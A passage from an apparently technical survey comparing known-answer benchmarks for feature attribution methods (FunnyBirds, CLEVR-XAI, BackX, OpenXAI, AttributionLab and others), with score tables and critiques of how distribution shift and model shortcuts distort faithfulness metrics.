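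A second check compared explanations from models trained on the real and the copied wine data. For SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, the mean squared difference was between 0.009 and 0.052, against 1.988 for random explanations. The comparison with random explanations is misleading because two independent sets of random numbers with variance 1 differ by about 2 on this measure, so any method that produces small numbers will do much better. L2X had the smallest difference, below 0.001, although its explanations of the copied data agreed with the Shapley values no better than random ones did.

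The metrics disagreed on the wine copy too, this time for a decision tree:

| Attribution method | Faithfulness correlation | ROAR | Shapley agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.007 | 0.698 | 0.004 |
| SHAP | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| SHAPR | 0.528 | 0.549 | 0.945 |
| LIME | 0.368 | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| MAPLE | 0.034 | 0.818 | 0.685 |
| L2X | −0.030 | 0.664 | −0.108 |
| breakDown | −0.042 | 0.625 | −0.064 |

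SHAPR ranked first on Shapley agreement and last on ROAR, where it scored well below random weights. MAPLE ranked first on ROAR but was close to random on faithfulness correlation. On the forest-fire copy, MAPLE again had good Shapley agreement (0.804) but a very low faithfulness correlation (0.080), similar to the result in the three-feature example.

The meaning of the ROAR column is unclear because the main text describes the score as an area under a curve, while the appendix defines it as a share of steps, like monotonicity. Under the appendix formula as printed, the new models are also trained on inputs without the top-ranked features but tested on inputs that keep only those features. If the software does the same, retraining doesn't remove the distribution shift, and SHAPR's poor result may be weak evidence about the quality of its explanations.

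Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, report a closer imitation. They grouped over seven million records of European flights into six clusters with different typical delays. They took 300 records from each cluster and made 100 slightly altered copies of each, for a total of 180,000. To make the copies, they added noise to the continuous columns, left the categorical ones unchanged, and drew the delay at random from the cluster's range. They report an average divergence of about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for XAI-Bench.

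The two figures come from different datasets, and altered copies of real records naturally resemble the originals. The procedure also doesn't provide the conditional distributions that are the main advantage of XAI-Bench. Because the delay is random within each cluster, the features can help a model predict the cluster but not how the delay varies within it.

Islam and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour model as their reference explanation, with feature weights taken from the model under test. They validated it partly by multiplying one feature at a time by two to six and measuring how much the prediction changed. The five features it ranked highest changed the prediction by 27.0% on average, and the five lowest by 15.9%. But a flight with one value multiplied by six is likely to be out of distribution, so this check has the same problem that the synthetic data should help to avoid.

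### Benchmarks since 2025

*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that attributions derived from the data may not match a model that has learned the data imperfectly, so it pairs each dataset with a handcrafted, perfectly accurate model. It includes XAI-Bench in this criticism, but XAI-Bench's Shapley formula uses the trained model's own outputs. The criticism applies better to *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes an attribution method and tests it on tables with 20 features. In two of its datasets, 15 of the features are pure noise, and the reference explanation comes from the formula that generated the labels. The network's test accuracy on the linear data was 92.1%, so its behaviour differed somewhat from that formula. If the network had learned to use a noise feature, an explanation that correctly reported this would be penalised.

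Another way to keep the inputs plausible is to change them very little. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses three features that take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in the trained model's output when the feature falls by one step. Every combination of values is valid, so the altered input stays in distribution without any fill, unless the feature is already at 0 and can't fall further.

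They scored explanations by their overlap with this reference, where 1 is perfect. The plain gradient scored 0.980, followed by LORE, a method based on decision rules, at 0.784 and Integrated Gradients at 0.642. KernelSHAP scored 0.601 and LIME 0.560. Yeh and colleagues' result for tiny changes implies that the gradient was almost guaranteed to do well. The benchmark tests sensitivity to a small change, so the lower scores of Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP don't mean that these methods fail to explain the difference from a reference value.

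*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a larger generator, a causal model with 100 to 1,000 features in which each feature depends on its parents plus Gaussian noise. It compares explanations with each feature's causal effect, which the known causal model determines. To run conditional SHAP on these data, the paper assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian, which is exact only if every feature depends linearly on its parents. If the relationships are nonlinear, an evaluator can generate unlimited complete examples but has no formula for the distribution of a missing feature given the rest, and must estimate it as they would with real data. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), which introduced the approach behind SHAPR, proposes a Gaussian approximation, a more flexible Gaussian copula that keeps each feature's own distribution, an empirical estimate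 from the available examples, or a combination of these.

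## Using synthetic images with removable parts or planted features

Conditional removal needs a formula for the data, and nobody has one for photographs. With synthetic images, an evaluator can avoid distribution shift in another way. Because a graphics program draws the images, the evaluator can remove an object from the scene and render the image again. The new image shows whatever was behind the object, with no patch or cut edge. The evaluator can also include scenes with objects removed in the training set, so that they aren't new to the model during the test.

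### How FunnyBirds removes a part

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, applied both ideas to cartoon birds. Every bird has the same neutral body, with one of 4 beaks, 6 sets of wings, 4 sets of feet, 3 kinds of eyes and 9 tails. They chose 50 of the 2,592 possible birds at random as the classes, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

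Half of the training images had zero to five parts removed at random. A bird with missing parts can fit several classes, so every class that has all the remaining parts counts as correct, with equal probability. If two classes differ only in their tails, for example, the target probability for a tailless bird is 50% for each.

These labels teach the model how to respond when evidence is missing. For photographs, we don't know r, the output that the remaining features justify, but here r is the training target. If a model has learned to give the tailless bird 50%, the fall from 100% to 50% comes entirely from losing the tail. However, training sets no such target for the logits, which some of the FunnyBirds tests use.

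### The FunnyBirds protocols

To compare an explanation with the birds' parts, the evaluator adds up the attributions inside each part's outline. A part counts as marked if it has at least a certain share of the total. Hesse and colleagues set this threshold to give the best balance between marking too few parts and marking too many. There are four main protocols:

- **Sufficient parts.** The list of classes shows which sets of parts are enough to identify a bird. The score is the share of such a set that the explanation marks, using whichever set fits the explanation best.
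- **Preservation check.** The evaluator removes every unmarked part and records how often the predicted class stays the same.
- **Deletion check.** The evaluator removes every marked part and records how often the predicted class changes.
- **Single deletion.** The evaluator removes each part alone and computes the rank correlation ρ between the attributions and the drops in the logit. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, so 0.5 means no relation.

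An explanation could pass the first three protocols by marking everything, so the fifth, distractibility, penalises marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. The sixth, target sensitivity, uses two classes that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. For example, if the bird has the beak and wings of one class and the feet and tail of the other, an explanation for the first class should favour the beak and wings. This protocol uses only images where the model's scores for the two classes depend on those parts in this way.

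### Results for 24 combinations

The overall score is the average of a completeness score, the single-deletion score, and target sensitivity. The completeness score combines the first three protocols with distractibility. Six attribution methods ran on all three standard networks, and two more ran only on the vision transformer.

| Attribution method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
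| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Attention rollout | | | 0.52 |
| Chefer LRP | | | 0.86 |

Attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers, and Chefer LRP adapts Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to transformers. The remaining four combinations use networks designed to be easier to explain. BagNet had the highest score of all, 0.90, followed by a B-cos network (0.82), X-DNN (0.79), which has no constant terms, and ProtoPNet (0.48), which compares image patches with stored examples.

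LIME's low scores are an artefact of how the average is calculated. In this set-up it only marks each region as important or not, so it has no single-deletion or target-sensitivity score, and the average counts both as zero. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91, about the same as Integrated Gradients. Attention rollout also loses a third of the possible total because it can't explain one class at a time.

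### Do the protocols agree?

They agree only in part. The table shows the seven methods on the transformer that have a single-deletion score.

| Attribution method | Sufficient parts | Preservation | Deletion | Single deletion | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Chefer LRP | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
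| Attention rollout | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Over all 24 combinations, the preservation scores have a rank correlation of 0.97 with the sufficient-parts scores and 0.89 with the deletion scores. Their correlation with single deletion is only about 0.2 over the 21 combinations that have both, and close to zero on the transformer alone. For example, RISE ranks first on single deletion but fifth on preservation, while the absolute version of Integrated Gradients ranks first on preservation but sixth on single deletion.

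Distribution shift probably doesn't explain these differences, since the models saw parts removed in the same way during training. Noise explains some of the smaller ones. When Hesse and colleagues trained the transformer again, the overall scores of the two methods they checked changed by less than 0.04, but the preservation and deletion scores changed by 0.10 to 0.13. The gap between RISE and Integrated Gradients on preservation is larger than any of these changes.

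ProtoPNet shows that an explanation can pass some protocols and fail others. It scored above 0.9 on the first three, but only 0.58 on distractibility and 0.24 on single deletion. The single deletion score corresponds to a rank correlation of about −0.5. Many of its patches were too large to be informative, with 18.5% containing four or five of the bird's parts.

### Parts that can replace each other

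Single deletion assumes that each part contributes separately to the output. Hesse and colleagues say openly that this need not hold for the real model, but argue that an attribution has to simplify the model in some such way. Suppose a network's logit for the correct class is

10 · max(tail, wings) + beak

where each part counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. The full bird scores 11. Removing the tail or the wings alone changes nothing, while removing both lowers the logit to 1.

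| Part | Attribution (Shapley value) | Drop when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 5 | 0 |
| Wings | 5 | 0 |
| Beak | 1 | 1 |
| Feet | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 |

An explanation with these attributions correctly identifies the tail and wings as the main evidence. It should pass the preservation and deletion checks. But its rank correlation with the logit drops from removing each part alone is zero, so it scores 0.5 on single deletion, the average for a random explanation. It also loses points on distractibility, because removing only the tail or only the wings lowers the logit by less than 5%.

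This kind of redundancy is common in FunnyBirds. Its 50 classes are drawn at random from 2,592 possible birds, so few classes share four parts. A bird without its tail still fits only one class in about 86% of cases on average, and a bird without its eyes in about 96%. In these cases, the training target for the incomplete bird is still 100% for the original class. A perfectly trained network would lose no confidence, and the training labels would do little to determine which part's removal should lower the logit most.

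Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods communicate the relative importance of parts poorly, but add that an attribution may be too crude a summary of the model. The redundancy makes the second explanation more plausible. BagNet's high score is also consistent with that explanation, for the same reason that BagNet leads the in-domain single-deletion test on photographs.

### Answer keys that require no removal

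A benchmark can also avoid distribution shift by leaving its test inputs unchanged. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) pairs rendered scenes of simple objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" An explanation scores well if most of its attribution falls within the outline of the sphere. The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complex.

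Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which Samek helped develop, did best, and Grad-CAM was one of the two worst. Integrated Gradients did well with a grey reference image, but with the usual black one only 27% of its attribution fell on the target object.

The key rests on the assumption that the network uses the object the question asks about. Arras and colleagues checked this by repeating the test with questions about colour, whose answers are visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which they take as support for the assumption. But the check is indirect, because it relies on the explanations that the benchmark is meant to judge. Removing the other objects and running the network again would have been more direct.

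Another option is to plant a feature that the model has to use. *Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) did this with text by picking two words at random and giving every training review that contained them the less common label, leaving the text itself unchanged. If all training reviews that mention "cotton candy" are positive, a faithful explanation of the model's prediction on a new cotton-candy review should name those words. The study accepted a model only if it followed the planted rule on at least 90% of the affected test reviews, and the average was 95%. On most of the complex models, the simple method of removing the word with the largest effect recovered the planted words better than LIME or SHAP.

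The 90% check doesn't show whether the model uses the planted words or others that usually appear with them. Sippy and colleagues repeat the procedure with different words and argue that bad luck should then affect all attribution methods equally. But correlated words can also bias the comparison against the more faithful method, and repetition doesn't remove this bias. A method that marks every word in a correlated group will always find the planted one, while a method that marks only the word the model uses will miss the planted one whenever the model uses a different word.

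### A trigger as the known cause

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduces BackX, a benchmark based on backdoor attacks from computer security. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a small pattern, the trigger, makes the model predict a class the attacker chose.

1. Add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some of the training images (10% in the main experiments) and change their labels to one fixed class.
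2. Train the network on the altered dataset.
3. Add the trigger to a test image, so that the network predicts the fixed class, and compute the attributions for that class.
4. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the pixels at the same positions in the clean image.
5. Run the network again and record whether it still predicts the fixed class.

The attack success rate is the share of images that the model still assigns to the fixed class, and lower is better. A second score, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the explanation ranks highly. A third score measures how far the fixed class's logit falls and how far the true class's logit recovers. It requires both because an adversarial change to a few pixels could lower the fixed class's logit without restoring the true class's.

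The planted trigger produced the fixed class in 100% of CIFAR-10 test images and 99.8% of ImageNet images. Networks trained with the trigger were slightly less accurate on clean images than those trained without it, at 92.8% compared with 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 71.7% compared with 72.4% on ImageNet.

This design solves the problem of choosing a fill, because the clean image shows exactly what would have been there without the trigger. If an explanation wrongly selects pixels outside the trigger, replacing them changes nothing, since the two images are identical there. The only strange inputs are images in which part of the trigger remains.

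Yang and colleagues try to prove that even these partly restored images stay in distribution, but their conclusion doesn't follow. They argue that such an image is never further from the clean image than the fully triggered one is, so it stays in distribution if the trigger is small enough not to change an ordinary network's prediction. But a network can recognise a dog behind half a watermark without having seen half a watermark in training. Unlike FunnyBirds, which trains its models on incomplete birds, BackX doesn't train its models on incomplete triggers. Yang and colleagues concede that some shift remains, and note that trigger recall avoids it because computing that score doesn't alter any image.

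### Four criteria for a benchmark

Yang and colleagues also propose four criteria for judging benchmarks:

- The evaluation should not change the model.
- It should not change the distribution of the inputs.
- It should have a correct answer against which to check the attributions.
- Its score should respond when the attributions change.

They give each benchmark a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Insertion and deletion get 2 points, losing one for distribution shift and one for having no correct answer. ROAR also gets 2, because it fixes the shift by changing the model. CLEVR-XAI loses points because the objects cast shadows, so useful evidence may lie outside their outlines, and because its scores measure only how much attribution falls inside a region. BackX gets 3.5, and no other benchmark gets more than 3.

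The criteria are sensible, but the totals depend on how Yang and colleagues apply them. They give BackX full marks for not changing the model because it uses the same backdoored network throughout, although nobody wants that network explained. For an evaluator checking an explanation of an existing classifier, BackX shows only which attribution methods worked on another network. Insertion and deletion, despite their other faults, test the existing classifier directly.

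The answer key is also less detailed than the third criterion suggests. The clean and triggered images differ only in the trigger, so the trigger as a whole must cause the change in prediction. But the network may have learned to detect just one corner of a watermark. An explanation that marks only that corner would then have low trigger recall despite being correct. The attack success rate would not penalize this explanation, because restoring the corner would undo the attack.

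BackX's main comparison covered nine attribution methods. Those based on gradients or integrated gradients generally beat the two that produce coarse heat maps, Grad-CAM and FullGrad. This may reflect the trigger more than faithfulness in general, since a coarse map can't trace a fine watermark. On FunnyBirds, which has larger features, Grad-CAM had the best overall score for VGG-16. Yang and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion as unreliable and slow. They also left out Layer-wise Relevance Propagation because it doesn't satisfy certain axioms, so BackX doesn't test the method that ranked first in CLEVR-XAI.

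### When the model ignores the answer key

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raises the main objection to known-answer benchmarks. Whoever builds a benchmark knows which features determine the labels, but a trained model may predict the same labels in another way. An explanation that accurately describes what the model does will then score badly because it differs from the known answer.

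They studied networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Benchmarks for such networks often plant a small pattern of nodes, called a motif, in each graph. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises one of their examples, in which the network's constant terms produce the answer "A" and the network never uses motif A. If every graph contains either motif A or motif B, a network can check only for B and answer "A" whenever B is absent. An explanation of the answer "A" that points to motif A would then be wrong.

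Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda found in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024) that this happens on standard benchmarks. They trained three kinds of graph network on four datasets, and all reached 100% accuracy. In one dataset, the official answer key for one class is a house-shaped motif, while graphs in the other class contain a ring. The house has one more edge than the ring, which raises the average number of edges per node from 2.00 to 2.08. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly by measuring that average, without recognising a house. Two of the other datasets allow the same shortcut.

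Fontanesi and colleagues wrote a second answer key that marks the nodes with many edges, and scored the same explanations against both keys. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The GESN network keeps its internal weights at their random starting values, while the GIN network learns them.

| Network, explained with Integrated Gradients | House motif as the key | Well-connected nodes as the key |
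|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |

The two networks give identical answers on every test graph, but their explanations fit different keys. Integrated Gradients probably works on both networks, and they probably learned different rules. This isn't certain, because the evidence about what each network learned comes from the explanations. Changing the number of edges while keeping the motif would test it directly. An evaluator with only the official key would conclude that Integrated Gradients works on GIN and does worse on GESN.

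A ground-truth explanation can also include more than the model needs. On another version of the house benchmark, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle within the house led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house.

### OpenXAI's conditions

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) make the same objection about tabular data in *OpenXAI*, a software library for comparing explanations. A model can be accurate while using features that are merely correlated with the ones in the answer key.

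Agarwal and colleagues' solution is SynthGauss, a data generator that produces well-separated clusters of examples. Features are independent within each cluster, and each cluster has its own list of influential features with known weights. Each feature has a 25% chance of being on a cluster's list, and the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. Agarwal and colleagues state that any accurate model trained on data that meet these conditions will follow these lists and weights.

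Independence does help with duplicates. The three small models agreed on all real data only because a and b were always equal. If a and b vary independently, the data contain many examples with a high a and a low b, and a model that uses the wrong feature will get them wrong.

But the conditions don't guarantee what Agarwal and colleagues need, because a highly accurate model can still ignore weak features. Suppose a and c are independent standard normal features and the label is the sign of a + 0.1c. The answer key lists both features, but a model that uses only a gets 96.8% of the labels right.

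The clusters cause a further problem because the model must identify an example's cluster before it can apply the right weights. Suppose feature 1 is around 6 in the first cluster and around 0 in the others. An accurate model may have to rely on feature 1 to recognise the first cluster, even if feature 1 isn't on that cluster's list. Setting it to 0 could make the model apply a different rule and change the output completely. A removal test would correctly show that feature 1 matters, but this result would be marked wrong against the answer key. The gradient for feature 1 would agree with the key because it would be close to zero well inside the cluster. The key describes the effect of small changes within a cluster, which is only one of the things people might want an explanation to describe.

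For the published scores, Agarwal and colleagues use a safer answer key, the coefficients of a logistic regression. These are part of the model itself, so the key can't differ from what the model learned, but it favours explanations that report slopes. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the key, while SHAP and gradient times input had only 0.29. As in the three-feature example at the start, a feature's weight and its weight times its value measure different things. Integrated Gradients normally multiplies by the input, so its perfect score suggests that this implementation leaves out that step.

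The objection affects the image benchmarks to different degrees. In FunnyBirds, only the sufficient-parts protocol takes its answers from the data, and it accepts any set of parts that identifies the bird. The other protocols remove parts and observe how the model responds. BackX also tests the model's dependence on the trigger, by comparing the same image with and without it. The objection applies more strongly to Data Staining and CLEVR-XAI, which check that the model's answers are right but do not change the feature that is supposed to cause them. An evaluator can rule out the problem by writing a network's weights by hand, but only for networks much simpler than those used in practice.

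## Testing the metrics where the right answer is known

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a small image classifier by hand, so they knew exactly which pixels it used. They ranked attribution methods by how well each found those pixels. To test insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n, they then checked whether each metric gave the same ranking.

A small trained network shows why Zhang and colleagues didn't rely on training. Its training set had only two images, one per class. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other showed a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It also classified both correctly when given only the edge objects, but it got only one right when given only the central objects, which is no better than guessing. They conclude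 that the network did not use the central objects, so an answer key listing both objects in each image would have been wrong.

This check is itself a removal test, and the network had never seen an image with one object missing. It may have used both objects in the intact images but given the same answer whenever the edge was empty. The example still shows that perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which features a network uses, as Fontanesi and colleagues found with graphs.

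### A network that counts colours

The main hand-set network receives an image with four coloured patches on a dark grey background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. It recognises colours with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For whole numbers x and i,

above(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting above(x, N) from above(x, N − 1) gives 1 only when x equals N. Every pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds up the three matches, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three numbers match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and these counts are the logits.

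The answer key follows from this design. Each pixel of the winning colour gets +1, and each background pixel gets 0. Each pixel of the other three colours gets −1 because it makes a rival colour more likely to win.

Zhang and colleagues can also make unfamiliar colours change the network's counts unpredictably, much as a grey patch can disrupt a trained classifier. They do this by adding channels that respond to any colour other than the four targets and the background, and connecting these channels at random to the counting layers.

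The tests use black (0, 0, 0) as the fill, and the background is (20, 20, 20) on a scale that goes up to 255. The two look almost the same to a person, but the network with the extra channels treats every black pixel as out of distribution. Without those channels, black pixels have no more effect on the counts than the background, which has none, so black is an ideal fill.

The reference value of an attribution method matters in the same way. Integrated Gradients failed the paper's accuracy threshold when the reference value was black and passed when it was the true background colour.

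### Agreement with the answer key

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their scores against the answer key, then computed the rank correlation between that ranking and each metric's ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric put the methods in exactly the right order.

| Metric | Network disrupted by unfamiliar colours | Network that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
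| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three metrics agreed better with the answer key when unfamiliar colours had no effect, which suggests that distribution shift makes them less accurate. But even without the shift, none of them recovered the correct order.

The evidence for the harm is weaker than the table suggests, because the rankings in the paper's appendix don't reproduce these correlations. Applying the standard formula to those rankings gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the disrupted network, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the other. The recalculated improvement is larger, but on the second network Sensitivity-n is the least accurate of the three metrics instead of the most accurate.

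The two networks also have different answer keys. In the appendix, only pixels of the winning colour count as correct for the disrupted network, while pixels of all four colours count for the other. This greatly affects methods that mark only supporting evidence, such as information bottleneck attribution, which ranks second with the narrower key and last with the wider one.

The printed deletion rankings are identical for the two networks, so the change in deletion's agreement with the key comes entirely from the reference ranking. If we use the wider key's ranking as the reference for both networks, the correlations change as follows.

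| Metric | Disrupted network | Other network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.40 | 0.43 |

This recalculation is approximate, because the attributions may also differ between the networks. It suggests that the unfamiliar colour mainly harmed insertion, which is plausible because insertion starts from an all-black image. Most of the change came from DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, which moved from last place to first on insertion.

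The appendix is also unclear about the second network. According to its headings, unfamiliar colours have no effect, but according to the text, the colour detector keeps its extra channels and remains susceptible to them. With only eight methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six published values does. The experiment supports the direction of both conclusions, but it can't show how much of a metric's error comes from distribution shift.

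The networks are also small and unusual. One of the hand-set designs has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, roughly half the parameter count of a small ResNet. None of the networks is a transformer. A trained network may respond to unfamiliar inputs less randomly than the added channels do, and its features are harder to describe than a list of colours.

### Why a perfect fill isn't enough

Part of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the output score. The logits are pixel counts, but the insertion and deletion tests track the probability of the winning colour, which hardly changes while that colour has a clear lead. Suppose the winning colour covers 300 pixels and the runner-up 200. Removing 90 pixels of the winning colour lowers its logit to 210 and its lead to 10, but its probability stays above 99.9%.

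The scoring of the attributions is another source of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues scale each map so that its largest value is 1 and combine two measures:

precision = share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels

recall = average size of the attributions on relevant pixels

Suppose 100 pixels are relevant, and an explanation assigns 1 to one of them, 0.1 to each of the other 99, and 0 to everything else. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.109, so its F₁ score is 0.20. Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, and this explanation ranks every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one. A high score from such a metric is therefore not an error, even though the F₁ score is low.

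The metrics were almost perfect on another hand-set network, which counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10. Removing 30 of them leaves the output at 10, so an ordinary removal test could make those pixels look irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the tests to remove one pixel at a time and record whether the output changed from the previous step. Black is the true background here, so it causes no shift. Across nine attribution maps and two uninformative baselines, the correlations with the answer key were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-n. However, the adapted insertion and deletion tests count the white pixels changed by the evaluator, so they measure almost the same thing as the answer key. The result shows that perturbation metrics can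 work very well when each step isolates one pixel's contribution, but designing such a test requires knowledge of the network.

### A correct gradient that scores like a random explanation

Linear models give a known answer without hand-set weights, because the trained weights are the exact slopes of the model's output. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained linear models and neural networks on credit records and photographs of skin lesions, and evaluated 4,744 explanations from seven attribution methods.

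Iselborn and colleagues started with a removal test that, like SRG, compares the two removal orders, but gives more weight to early changes. On the linear models, the plain gradient scored only slightly better than random attributions, although it describes those models exactly. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP scored higher. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, any attribution that satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n gets the best possible score on this test, and both of these methods satisfy it on linear models.

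The gradient does poorly because replacing a negative value with the fill increases it. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 and a value of −2, and the fill is 0. Replacing −2 with 0 raises the output by 6. The gradient is correct that increasing this feature raises the output, but it also ranks the feature near the top, and in the removal test, removing a top-ranked feature is supposed to lower the output. Iselborn and colleagues rescaled their data to have an average of zero, so many values are negative, and the test counts a correct slope as an error for those features.

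This is the difference between weight alone and weight times value, and it affects real data as much as it did the three-feature example. The test validly gives higher scores to attributions that explain the difference from the fill, but it is unsuitable for choosing a method to show how a small change would affect the output.

Iselborn and colleagues propose a modified score, the directed prediction change, which accounts for whether the evaluator raised or lowered the feature and whether its attribution is positive or negative. A rise in the output then improves the gradient's score if the gradient predicted it. The modified score improved the results of methods that report slopes, though less on images than on tabular data. It needs only 40 runs of the model per explanation, compared with 640 for a stable estimate of infidelity, and has no random variation.

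### Changing what a language model knows

Knowledge editing changes what a large language model treats as true about a particular subject. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses this technique to obtain written explanations that are known to match the edited model. It then tests how often each faithfulness metric scores such an explanation higher than one that doesn't match, where guessing would give 0.50.

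The experiments covered seven metrics and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. No metric scored above 0.50 on every combination of model and task. The most reliable one, which measures whether the answer changes when the model's written reasoning is paraphrased, was significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements. No metric was significantly better than chance on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

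These metrics evaluate written explanations, so the results don't carry over directly to feature attributions. But several of them also alter a text and measure the change in output, which the paper suggests may partly reflect the model's sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs. The faithfulness labels also depend on how well the edit to the model worked. If the model still draws on its original knowledge for some questions, an explanation labeled faithful may not be faithful.

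### Three metrics that can't all be satisfied

Even with a known model and no distribution shift, the metrics can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For any two of these metrics, they give two explanations of the same output that the metrics rank in opposite order.

Their example has four features, here called a, b, c and d, each either present or absent. Every combination is a valid input, so removing features never produces an impossible one. The output is 20 when all four are present, and the other outputs that matter are as follows.

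| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| b, c, d | 8 |
| a, c, d | 17 |
| a, b, d | 18 |
| a, b, c | 19 |
| b, c | 7 |
| c, d | 6 |
| a, d | 5 |
| a, b | 1 |

Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and 1 for d. The example compares three explanations. Infidelity uses single-feature removals, and the other two metrics use each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

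| Attributions for a, b, c, d | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | a, b | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | b, c | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | c, d | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attributions in the first row equal the single-feature drops, so their infidelity is zero, but they are the worst of the three on both other metrics. Feature a has a large effect when all the other features are present, but a and b alone give an output of only 1, so the first explanation has poor sufficiency. The third explanation has excellent comprehensiveness for the same reason, because removing c and d leaves only a and b.

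The three metrics can disagree even when they are all calculated correctly, because each tests a different claim about the model. When features interact, one explanation may not score best on all three. Choosing better replacement values for the removed features can't eliminate this disagreement, nor can retraining the model.

The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with trained networks. We need experiments to find that out, such as those on XAI-Bench and FunnyBirds, where the metrics also disagreed even though there was little or no distribution shift to cause it.

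Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices involved in designing any metric: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response to each, and how to combine the results. They show that eight common metrics, including AOPC, insertion and faithfulness correlation, differ only in these choices. They argue that the term "faithfulness" doesn't determine the choices, so an evaluator has to justify them by the purpose of the explanation.

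The case study is credit refusals in the United States, where a lender must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, the lender can find these by looking for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of applicants at or just above the passing score or the average of all applicants. Choosing between these averages is much like choosing a fill, and it can change the answer. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for credit history, while applicants at or just above the passing score average 14 and 20, and all applicants average 25 and 21. The main reason is credit history by the first comparison and income by the second.

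Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a different procedure, which uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. They conclude that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others.

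### Checks that need no answer key

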